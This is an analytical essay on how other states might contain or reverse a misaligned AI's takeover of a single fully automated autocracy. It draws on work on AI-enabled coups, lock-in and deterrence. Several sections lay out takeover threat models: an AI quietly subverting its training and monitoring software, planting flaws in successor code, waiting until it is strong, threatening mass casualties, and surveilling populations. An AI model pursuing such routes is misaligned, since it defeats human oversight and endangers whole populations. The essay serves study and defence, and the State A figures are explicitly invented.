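# Foreign Intervention Against an AI Takeover Confined to One State

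## An AI takeover confined to one state

In a confined AI takeover, an artificial intelligence gains lasting control of one country while other countries stay under human government. This has never happened, and few writers have dealt with the exact case. Most of the reasoning about it draws on related subjects such as coups, dictatorship, nuclear strategy and sanctions. The other countries might contain the AI, weaken it by cutting its trade, or remove it by force, but any of these might work only if they act before the takeover is complete.

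A *misaligned AI takeover* happens when AI systems pursuing goals their operators did not intend gain lasting control that humans cannot take back by ordinary means, such as a shutdown order, a dismissal or a court ruling. The term excludes a human dictator with obedient AI systems, whom outsiders can still threaten, bargain with or outlive. A *fully automated autocracy* is a state under one ruler or small group in which AI systems do the work of the army, police, administration and key industry. Such a state has not necessarily suffered a takeover, since the ruler may still be in command, but a takeover there would be very hard to undo. A takeover is *confined* if the AI controls the territory and forces of only one state.

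The *intervening states* are the states outside the takeover that consider acting against it. They could aim at *containment*, which means keeping the AI from extending its control beyond the state it holds without removing it, or at *reversal*, which means ending the AI's control and returning government to humans. Judging any plan requires distinguishing these aims, because a blockade that holds for ten years while the AI still runs the capital achieves containment but not reversal.

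### Open rule and rule through a figurehead

An AI might rule openly in its own name, with the old ruler dead or gone. It might also rule through a human figurehead, such as a president who still signs decrees and receives ambassadors while AI systems choose what he reads, draft what he signs and carry it out.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on the history of imperial China to make a distinction that helps describe this second arrangement. *Auctoritas* is the right to decide, and *potestas* is the capacity to process the information on which decisions rest. A ruler can keep the first while someone else gains the second, without anyone seizing the throne. At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, which gave officials a strong reason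 to keep the truth from the emperor. Under the Tang, eunuchs who began as messengers for urgent military orders came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and in time their power exceeded the chancellor's. Niu is concerned with slow drift in ordinary administration, and thinks that talk of sudden loss of control may obscure it. Applying the idea to a takeover therefore stretches it, but the mechanism still applies reasonably well. A ruler who gets intelligence briefings, draft orders and reports on who is loyal from the same AI has no independent way to check any of them.

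A figurehead is probably the harder case for foreign governments, though this is an inference, since none of the writers above discusses foreign policy towards such a state. The country keeps its embassies, its treaties and a head of state who denies, perhaps sincerely, that a takeover has happened. In principle he could check by ordering the AI systems shut down and seeing whether they stop, but he has little reason to try, and nobody else has the authority to give the order.

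### Why an autocracy may be the easier target

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Nexus*, makes the most direct argument that dictatorships are vulnerable to an AI takeover. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he told Gardels that a dictatorship is a centralised network in which information flows to one hub and all orders come from it. Whoever controls the dictator therefore controls the country, and Harari thinks autocrats are easy to manipulate because they tend to be paranoid. His evidence is that generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution toppled one.

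In another interview, SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari compares this with the United States. An AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and NGOs. In an authoritarian system it "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual". *Nexus* calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide of the same name.

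This is close to the case at hand, but it gives the AI influence only over the ruler. A courtier who controlled an emperor still needed guardsmen to obey orders and clerks to collect taxes. An AI that influenced an ordinary dictator would need such people too, and they could refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how that last check could disappear in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators, they point out, rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and this reliance spreads power through society. AI systems able to do those jobs would end it. The report describes four ways in which someone could then take a country with military AI:

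- The armed forces' AI systems obey one person ahead of the law.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into an early AI system, and that system passes it on to the later systems it helps to design, until some of them reach the military.
- An attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else seizes or disables many automated weapons at once.
- AI designs and builds a new force quickly and in secret.

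None of these requires control of the whole military. Historically a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the rest from intervening.

The report is mainly about human usurpers, but an AI pursuing its own goals could take the usurper's place in each of these routes. The report allows for something like this. If humans stage a coup with deceptively misaligned systems, which hide their real goals, those systems might then seize power themselves. A dictator's automation drive could end the same way. The report also warns against relying on a single AI supplier, because every system would then share any hidden loyalty or software flaw. Copies of a single model would also need no recruiting, whereas a human plotter has to recruit officers one by one and hope that none of them informs.

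Forethought says such coups could also occur in established democracies. Its proposed safeguards include several independent suppliers, legislative oversight and a rule that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. All of these divide authority, and an autocrat would likely refuse the last one. So Harari seems right that autocracies are more vulnerable than democracies, though he may overstate the difference.

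### Would a fearful ruler hand over the army?

Harari's account of history also gives rulers good reason to keep AI out of their inner circle. He says autocrats most fear a subordinate who becomes more powerful than they are and whom they cannot control, and AI fits that description.

Political scientists call a version of this problem the guardianship dilemma. A dictator needs soldiers to defeat mass movements, but those soldiers can overthrow him. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that they can also betray him by standing aside while a crowd overthrows him. On this account, a competent army worries a dictator mainly because it often survives a change of regime intact, and so has little motive to save him. Rulers therefore put competence first only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. A ruler who accepts a less competent army for his own safety might accept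 a less automated one for the same reason.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that authoritarian regimes will find that "machine loyalty" is not real loyalty, and that AI will leave them less secure in the longer term. Automated repression also makes mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a "calibration dilemma" in which a system that flags too many innocent people creates grievances and overwhelms the security services with false alarms, while one tuned to flag fewer misses real challengers.

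These are decent reasons to expect some autocrats to hold back. They might keep a human bodyguard, or split their automated forces between rival suppliers. But an AI army can look like the way out of Paine's dilemma, because it is competent and has no visible ambitions or career to protect under the next regime. To turn it down, the ruler would have to distrust a system that had passed every test he set. Niu expects rulers to submit to algorithmic advisers voluntarily in many cases, because the advisers make government more efficient, and Forethought expects war or the threat of it to rush deployment. The objection makes a fully automated autocracy less likely, but the danger remains if even one ruler automates anyway.

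### Why the people inside could not undo it

Dictators normally lose power to people in their own country. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports figures based on political scientist Milan Svolik's records of how autocrats left office from 1948 to 2008, with updates through 2012. Coups accounted for as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s, then fell to less than 10 percent. Revolts rose from 4 percent to 12 percent after the Cold War, and to a quarter in 2010–2012. The data are old, but they show the threats an AI ruler would have to guard against, all of which depend on people whose work the regime needs.

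In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain to Filan how coup plotters succeed. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid bloodshed, so the plotters' main task is to convince each of them that the others have already accepted the new order. They capture the radio station and announce a victory. They also gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A minority of the army can win this way. But an automated force has no officers whose expectations plotters could shift.

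Mutiny stops being an option for a similar reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it harms them or the population they come from, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints because drones, unlike soldiers, have no relatives in the crowds they are sent to control.

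A strike works only if the country needs the strikers. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that gave way to more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country could not function without those people's cooperation. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate, and Forethought expects the same to apply to civil disobedience generally.

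That leaves a mass uprising, but the evidence from human regimes is discouraging. According to *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, protest campaigns can bring down regimes, but in most cases only when the military allows it. An army under the AI's control would not allow it. The AI might also predict unrest and stop it before it grew large enough to matter, a possibility that *Gradual Disempowerment* raises for any state with advanced surveillance.

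The more complete the automation, the more completely these routes close. If a few thousand technicians still maintain the power grid or the chip stores, they have leverage, and a sensible intervening state would try to reach them. With full automation, the population loses nearly all its power to remove the ruler. It could still pass information abroad, and it would have to form the human government needed to reverse the takeover. The force to remove the ruler would have to come from outside, as it did against Nazi Germany, although the Allies fought human soldiers, who could surrender.

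### How far off this is

In April 2025 Forethought judged that AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup, and that the danger required far more capable systems. Models could already learn to deceive users about their intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. Robots also had to improve significantly before they could match humans at all physical tasks. Forethought also noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

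That assessment is now eighteen months old, and AI has advanced quickly since, so the gap in skill is smaller than it was, though it is hard to say by how much. A high score on coding or mathematics problems is weak evidence that a system could run a tax office or supply an army for years without human help. Capable systems would also have to be widely deployed. The coup routes that use a state's existing forces need fully autonomous weapons in wide service, and a fully automated autocracy would need fully autonomous systems throughout its police, ministries and key industries. No government is known to have come near that level of deployment.

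### What "confined" assumes

An AI that took over one government would still be far from controlling the world. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, and that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP. A takeover can stay confined to one state only while power remains divided in this way.

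For a takeover to be confined to one state, the AI must have no decisive foothold abroad. It would probably have some foothold, such as copies on rented foreign servers, stolen passwords or paid agents, since borders do little to stop software. A foothold is decisive if it lets the AI command another state's forces or block that state's decision to act.

The intervening states must also have *independent capacity*, meaning people, industry, weapons and computing that they can use without relying on the AI that has taken over. If their ministries and air defences run on the same model, being outside the captured state gives them very little protection.

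A confined takeover needs an AI strong enough to hold a state but too weak, at least for now, to overpower the others. This range is narrower than it first appears. The most plausible way for an AI to fall within it is for other states to have AI of similar strength that humans still control. Both conditions are easier to believe for a country behind the leaders in AI. Forethought warns that very rapid progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others, so that a coup in the leading country could end in control of the rest of the world.

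The table illustrates these conditions with made-up figures for State A, an invented, fully automated autocracy in which a misaligned AI has taken control.

| | State A | Intervening states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | 8% | 70% |
| Share of world AI computing | 10% | 90% |
| Nuclear warheads it can deliver to targets abroad | 100 | not specified |
| Source of advanced chips | all imported | not specified |

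On paper, the intervening states are far stronger than State A, with almost nine times its output and nine times its AI computing. This advantage holds only if they act together and the AI has no influence over their 90 percent of the computing. The remaining 22 percent of world output belongs to countries that have not joined them, any of which could keep trading with State A.

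## The view that intervention would come too late

On the most pessimistic view, the intervening states' lead over State A in output and computing would not help them. By the time foreign governments recognised the takeover, the AI would already have an army, the industry to supply it and weapons terrible enough to deter attack. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, bases this conclusion on the order in which he expects events to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), base it on the gap in ability between humans and a *superintelligence*, an AI that outthinks all of humanity together. All three discuss a takeover of the whole world, so applying their arguments to a single state is an inference.

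### Shulman's sequence

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman describes a takeover that starts with software. An AI that turns armed robots on people is doing something its trainers would have penalised, so their controls must already have failed. Those controls are all software, including the program that adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in response to human feedback, the tools for inspecting those weights, and any lie detector that researchers may one day build. An AI can alter all of them by breaking into the servers it runs on or, if developers use it to write code for its successors, by leaving weaknesses in that code to use later.

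This stage could go unnoticed, because test results would still look good and governments would still believe their AI was safe and useful. As a human precedent, Patel recalled that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had revealed a way to give himself secret access to machines running it. Shulman thinks humanity could lose at this stage, long before any fighting starts.

The AI then has good reason to wait. The number of giant server farms is limited, and outsiders can find and destroy them. While it waits, people keep supplying those sites and building factories, chips and robots with its help. Shulman expects distrust between states to speed up this buildup. A country a year or two ahead of its rivals can put off building a robot army that might overthrow it, but once the rivals draw close it may decide to take the risk. The takeover might then consist of a largely automated military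 disobeying a commander's order. A country without such a military would also be exposed if AI ran its industrial robots.

In Shulman's account, some AIs might move before the robots were ready, because delay risked discovery or because newer models would soon replace them. An AI with mass-casualty weapons could threaten to kill most of a country's people, and the government would have to decide whether destroying a server farm was worth that risk. Patel objected that a government should accept terrible losses rather than lose all power permanently. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death and an AI's promises, which might even be true. The threat would hold off countermeasures while the AI built machines that could keep it running without people, though Shulman does not claim that the threat would win the world by itself. The AI could meanwhile offer technology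 to governments that had fallen behind.

Surveillance would then prevent rebellion. When Patel brought up the Taliban and the Vietcong, who outlasted a far better armed United States, Shulman answered that American forces in both wars could destroy any fixed position but could not stamp out violence between individuals under the ethical, legal and reputational limits on them. An AI might observe no such limits, and it would have enough labour to watch and listen through billions of phones. A foreign army would therefore have no uprising to support it, and would find few people able to guide it, hide its agents or tell it what was happening in the capital.

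Shulman is pessimistic about stopping a takeover in its late stage. If humans do prevent one, he expects them to do it well before then. He doesn't think takeover is inevitable, and in 2023 he put the chance of a forcible one at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He thinks the plotting stage would be "astonishingly difficult" for the AI, which would have to keep producing whatever its human evaluators rated highly, including good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion.

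### What the AI could not do without

Even on this account, the AI has serious weaknesses early on. Anyone can hide its weights on cheap hard disks, but running them takes large server farms, which foreign intelligence services could find. Shulman gave Patel the example of a model with 80 terabytes of weights, at a time when leading chips had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. At those sizes, a single running copy would need 500 to 1,000 chips just to hold the weights. The AI could reduce this weakness over time by designing different chips or by packing many of its abilities into smaller models. A model that only has to steer a weapon, for example, doesn't need most of a general system's knowledge.

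The AI would also depend on global supply chains. Shulman thinks this would do little to help humans if the AI stayed hidden, because those supply chains would build everything it needed. This dependence would constrain an AI that revealed itself too soon. Such an AI might try to rebuild industry from a self-contained base, but with current technology that base would have to be very large, and a smaller one would need manufacturing methods the AI had not yet developed. Shulman thinks the chip supply chain protects people mainly by giving governments a way to regulate AI before a takeover.

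State A imports all its advanced chips, so if the takeover were revealed early, foreign suppliers could cut it off and leave the AI with only the chips it had. An AI that planned ahead would presumably stock up first, or have State A buy the equipment to make its own. The AI is therefore easiest to stop when foreign governments have the least reason to think they should, and the pessimistic view holds up fairly well despite Shulman's concessions.

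### The argument from superior capability

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that humanity would lose a war against a superintelligence. Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their comparison of such a war to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". Humans could not prepare for weapons based on science they had not discovered, just as the cavalry could not have prepared for machine guns and aircraft.

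MIRI's *The Problem* makes this argument more explicitly. It asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week, they would do about 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to stay useful or undetected until it could strike decisively. It could try several routes to power at once and would need only one to work.

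If this is right, planning an intervention is close to pointless, because a plan for a blockade or a strike covers only the countermoves its planners thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to use force earlier. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they propose an international ban on building superintelligence and accept that the countries that join may have to attack one that insists on going ahead.

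A claim about methods that nobody can foresee is hard to test. Patel put a version of this claim to Shulman, noting that a player can be sure of losing to an advanced chess program without knowing how. Shulman replied that people can still describe how strong players build up an advantage, and that if a takeover is likely, sketching some ways it could happen should not be very hard. A critic can dispute Shulman's steps one at a time, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to accept the outcome without the steps. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

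Another question is how quickly an AI could turn its ideas into hardware. MIRI grants that thinking 10,000 times faster does not mean inventing things 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But it argues that a fast thinker would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations so that they need few real tests. Kraus accepts that such methods could bring very large gains in speed, but doubts that they would make the hardest inventions easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans. He adds that intelligence is not the same as power, and that billions of other capable AI agents might stand in the way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans could not reliably steer those agents either, so the agents might well collude with one another.

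The comparison between armies leaves out manufacturing. A modern army would beat a medieval one with equipment that factories have already built. After a week of superhuman research, State A might have two centuries' worth of new ideas but the same missiles as before. Turning the ideas into weapons would take materials and machine tools, and outsiders might see or interrupt some of that work. So the argument is weakest just after the takeover and gets stronger the longer the AI is left alone.

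### What an automated army could do without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, makes a similar case with much weaker AI, about as able as skilled humans. Suppose that training such a system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The inputs come from an older forecast in which such AI arrives around 2036, so the total is only an illustration. The copies would also be equivalent to people working at computers, and would still need factories and weapons.

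Karnofsky's idea of an "AI headquarters" is close to a confined takeover. Once humans realised that AIs were acting together against them, they could attack the few places that housed most of the servers. The AIs would need territory they could defend, and might get it by using military equipment they already operated or by striking a deal with a government. Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that a headquarters could build up enough destructive power to make humans hesitate to attack it, "as many relatively small countries have today". The full extent of the threat might remain unclear even after everyone could see the AIs gathering resources. The AI in State A would have these advantages from the start, but it could not count on help from AIs around the world, as Karnofsky's headquarters does. Humans who shut those AIs down lose the use of their own servers and robots, which makes it easier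 for the headquarters to outgrow them.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes about a race between states. He argues that robot factories could supply the leading country with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He also expects superintelligence to speed up weapons research, but thinks a decisive military advantage needs "no godlike advances". His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched that army in numbers, yet destroyed it in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The example supports the pessimists only if the AI has the lead, and State A looks more like Iraq because it has far less AI computing than its opponents.

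### From the whole world to one state

When Patel asked whether AI might help rival countries check each other's intentions, Shulman answered that in his scenario "all the AIs in the world have been subverted", so none of them was really working for people. That assumption doesn't hold if the takeover is confined to one state. The table applies each claim to State A, assuming the intervening states have independent capacity. The judgements are inferences, since none of these writers makes this comparison.

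| Claim | In a confined takeover | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of the computers first, without noticing | Holds in State A; other states still control their own computers | Skill at hacking, or a part in designing later systems |
| People go on building the AI's industry and robots | Holds in State A and among its suppliers, but limited by its 8% of world output and its need for imported chips | Automated industry |
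| The army stops obeying humans | Holds in State A only | An automated army |
| Mass-casualty weapons make attackers hesitate | Holds, since State A already has 100 warheads | Control of existing weapons |
| Surveillance defeats insurgency | Holds in State A only | Automated police and monitoring |
| AI systems everywhere assist the takeover | Fails | Control of systems abroad |
| The AI beats any military by means nobody can foresee | Doubtful; if true, the takeover would probably not stay confined | Superintelligence |

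Most of the steps in Shulman's sequence could still happen within State A's borders, and those steps do not require superintelligence. The case that intervention would come too late to reverse the takeover is therefore fairly strong. An outside force would face an automated army and a nuclear threat, with almost no help from the population. The case that it would come too late to contain the takeover is much weaker, because humans would still control the armies and factories of other states.

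Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not fit the confined case well, because that case assumes an AI too weak to overpower other states. If a takeover stayed confined for several years, that would be some evidence that the AI could not yet win, though the AI might also be growing stronger.

That last possibility is probably the best reply a pessimist has, but it depends on how fast State A's economy grows. Situational Awareness treats growth of tens of percent a year as plausible once robots can do all physical work. If State A's economy grew by 30 percent a year and the combined economy of the intervening states by 3 percent, State A would overtake them in a little over nine years. If its economy doubled every year, it would need a little over three. Both figures assume that State A can get the chips. The intervening states could prevent this by automating just as fast, but they would be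 handing their own industry and armies to AI, as State A did. They could also lose control of their computers without noticing, in which case State A would be only the visible part of a wider takeover.

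## The view that the rest of the world could contain or reverse it

State A can overtake its opponents only if it grows much faster than they do for years without interference, and the optimistic view is that they can interfere. They begin with about nine times State A's output and AI computing power, State A depends on imported chips, and most of the world's engineers, soldiers and factory workers live elsewhere. The AI must turn its small base into a winning position before the intervening states use their much greater resources against it.

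The case for this view has to draw on works about other questions, such as whether one country could outgrow all the others, how long a dictatorship can last, and how the United States should prepare for powerful AI. None of them argues that outsiders could contain or reverse a confined takeover, so every application of them to State A is an inference.

### The balance of resources

Forethought's openly speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether economic growth alone could give a country a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. It explains when a lead in output matters most, but leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily.

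The essay considers what happens once AI and robots can do all the work. Today's economies cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. An automated economy can, because it can spend its output on more robots and computers, which then produce still more output. Growth therefore speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The essay models each country's output as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

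With output measured as a percentage of today's world total and an arbitrary k of 0.001, the intervening states, which trade freely with one another, initially grow at 7 percent a year and State A at 0.8 percent. After ten years, their output is 70 ÷ 0.3 = 233, while State A's is 8 ÷ 0.92 = 8.7. Their output has risen from about 9 times State A's to about 27 times.

Free trade makes many countries grow like a single large one. In Forethought's example, the United States has 25 percent of world output and cannot outgrow the other 75 percent if those countries trade among themselves. A country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. State A's bloc would have only 30 percent even if every uncommitted country joined it.

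This result is the opposite of the earlier one, in which State A grew by 30 percent a year and its opponents by 3 percent, because Forethought's example gives every country the new technology at the same time, while the earlier calculation assumed that only State A had automated. An early start can greatly increase a country's share of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. That figure is consistent with an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's. The same calculation takes State A from 8 percent to 41 percent, and State A and the uncommitted countries would then together produce more than half of world output.

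A small country also suffers more from losing its trade. Forethought notes that chipmaking depends on steps carried out in many countries, and imagines the United States having to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. In its example, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third, so a country that started with more than half of world output would still produce more than the rest combined. State A would presumably lose more than its opponents, because fewer of the essential steps happen there.

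Forethought's main doubt about one country pulling ahead is that others can copy its technology, by learning from published results or by buying a robot and taking it apart. If State A took the lead, the intervening states could use this to catch up. But State A could copy from them as well, and it would probably be better at keeping secrets. Forethought expects American companies to spread technology abroad because they compete for foreign customers, but thinks a small group that had seized power and automated the economy could block such sales. An AI ruler would have the same control. And if State A's research ran at a hundred times human speed, a design that took human engineers a year to imitate would be obsolete before they finished, so the intervening states would need AI of similar ability to benefit much from copying.

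The intervening states also have to use their resources in time. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had a far larger combined economy than Nazi Germany, yet Germany conquered most of Europe before all three were fighting it. Greater resources give the intervening states a good chance of winning a long contest but don't guarantee that they will enter it early enough.

### Why several states are harder to lock in than one

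Writers on *lock-in*, the possibility that a regime or set of values becomes permanent, have mostly worried about a government that rules the whole world. The economist Bryan Caplan discusses this worry in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter he excerpted on Econlib (2005), where he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He argues that a regime can last if each new generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. But freer countries can weaken it simply by being better off, because it must either let its future leaders learn from them, which demoralises those leaders, or fall dangerously behind.

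Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a regime that ruled everyone would have no freer neighbours. A Cato Institute essay argues similarly that the West's example played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Foreign armies also matter, and *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that pressure from other states is one of the main ways totalitarianism has lost, and that a global regime would not face it.

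In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. State A has nothing like that support, but lock-in may be possible without it. A much smaller regime might also last a very long time if nobody dared attack it.

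State A would still face free rivals, but it would have solved the succession problem. An AI need not die, and 80,000 Hours suggests that methods such as digital error correction could keep its goals constant. The example of freer countries would also have much less effect. According to an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile, Caplan thought that news of life elsewhere made new leaders more willing to relax the regime, and an AI would not be replaced by new leaders. The people of State A might know how foreigners live, but their discontent could not remove the AI. Outsiders could apply only material pressure, through trade, technology and force.

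A version of Caplan's dilemma might still apply to the AI itself. To keep up with its rivals, it would have to change its own design or build more capable successors, and it might be unable to ensure that they shared its goals, just as the humans who built it failed to ensure that it shared theirs. If it froze its design to be safe, it would gradually fall behind. This is speculative, and it offers only limited hope, because a successor that turned against the AI would have no obvious reason to return power to people.

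The intervening states might want a joint military command, shared surveillance to find the AI's agents, and emergency powers over computing, but they would also have to be careful about how closely they united. In a chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could pave the way for totalitarianism. He gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, and thinks the world may need stronger international institutions despite the danger. For a confined takeover, an alliance of separate governments seems safer than a merged one, because if an AI captured a merged government, nobody outside it would be left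 to oppose the AI.

### Regimes that fell to invasion and one that changed from within

The clearest historical examples of outsiders reversing a takeover are the defeats of Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. The Allies ended Nazi rule after twelve years by invading and occupying Germany. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years of rule. Vietnamese troops invaded in December 1978 and captured the capital, Phnom Penh, in January 1979. Neither regime had become milder before it was invaded, and the invaders did not wait for a better successor.

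Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge are imperfect precedents for State A. Neither regime had nuclear weapons, and both had attacked the countries that later removed them. Germany had invaded much of Europe, and the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly raided Vietnamese villages. These attacks gave the victims a reason to accept the losses of a war. An AI that understood this history could avoid provoking its neighbours until it was strong. The invaders also fought human soldiers, many of whom fled or surrendered, and then found local people to staff a new administration. Invaders of State A could still recruit local people, though machines would have replaced most of its officials long before.

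The Soviet Union is closer to State A because it had nuclear weapons from 1949. The United States and its allies chose to contain it instead of invading. George Kennan, the American diplomat who made the case for containment in 1947, expected Soviet power to mellow or break up if other countries stopped it from expanding. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev loosened political control and declined to use force to keep the communist governments of Eastern Europe in power. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

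People disagree about how far outside pressure caused the Soviet collapse. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2009), thinks that communism could have lasted forever with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, and that Stalin would have answered the American military build-up of the 1980s with show trials. Several readers objected that the Soviet economy was already failing and that Gorbachev had few options left. If Caplan is right, containment mostly held the Soviet Union in check until Gorbachev came to power, whereas his critics' account implies that it also put a weak economy under greater strain. On either account, the regime ended because human leaders chose to reform it and did not order enough violence to save it.

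North Korea shows that containment can last for decades without ending a regime. Other states have deterred it from invading the South since 1953, and the Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years. Containment has kept the regime within its borders but has not freed the people who live there.

### Containment without an expected end

80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to some combination of foreign competition, internal resistance and succession. In a fully automated State A, the population would lose nearly all its power to resist, and there might never be a succession. So the intervening states could not copy Kennan's policy and wait for the regime to soften. They would have to contain the AI either indefinitely or until they were ready to reverse the takeover.

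Containment would be hard to sustain indefinitely even if it were very reliable in any given year. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have a 64 percent chance (0.99^45) of lasting 45 years, roughly the length of the Cold War, and a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, its chance of lasting a century would be 90 percent. The actual risk would change over time, rising if State A grew stronger or if other governments lost interest after several quiet decades. The AI would not have to leave power through retirement or elections, so it could wait for a foreign government that enforced containment carelessly.

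The area to be contained might also grow. Forethought says a country could also outgrow the rest of the world by seizing unclaimed resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that could build industry in space would no longer need much territory on Earth. The intervening states would eventually have to monitor State A's rocket launches as closely as its borders.

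Preparing for reversal would mean keeping suitable forces ready, staying in touch with people inside State A, planning a human government to replace the AI, and deciding when to act. If the intervening states' lead were growing, as in the calculation where it tripled in ten years, they could wait and might later find a safer way to disable the AI. If State A were catching up, each year of waiting would make reversal harder. The timing therefore depends heavily on how accurately outsiders could measure State A's growth, which the AI would have every reason to hide. Even with a growing economic lead, the intervening states would still face State A's 100 warheads, so waiting could improve their odds of winning a war without reducing the damage in the worst case.

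### Surviving what the AI does from inside its borders

Containment also requires the intervening states to withstand cyberattacks, engineered diseases, bribery and propaganda from State A. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, offers a strategy that could help with this. The paper is about a different problem, a race between rival states to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Frelinger and Mueller think such a race is dangerous because each side expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

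The strategy would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course the technology took, rather than try to win that race or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The best known was the *second-strike force*, nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used in reply, which left an opponent with little to gain from attacking first. Computing centres, power supplies and chip factories that could survive sabotage might similarly leave State A with little to gain from an attack. The strategy would support containment, but it includes no way to remove the AI.

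Hardening the rest of society would involve more ordinary precautions. Governments could disconnect the controls of weapons, power stations and water systems from public networks, stockpile medicines, and require several people to approve any dangerous action. If an AI had to deceive five guards and had an even chance with each, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time, assuming the guards judged independently. But a convincing forged order might fool them all at once. Disconnected systems can also be attacked. Stuxnet, a computer worm written by human programmers, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. These measures would make it harder for the AI to capture other countries' weapons, but would not affect the weapons it already had.

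The main objection is that defences may not keep pace with the threats. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that American defence planning relies on weapons and science advancing at compatible speeds, and that AI will end this. For example, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict the shapes of proteins as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold did within a few years. The first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They also warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten.

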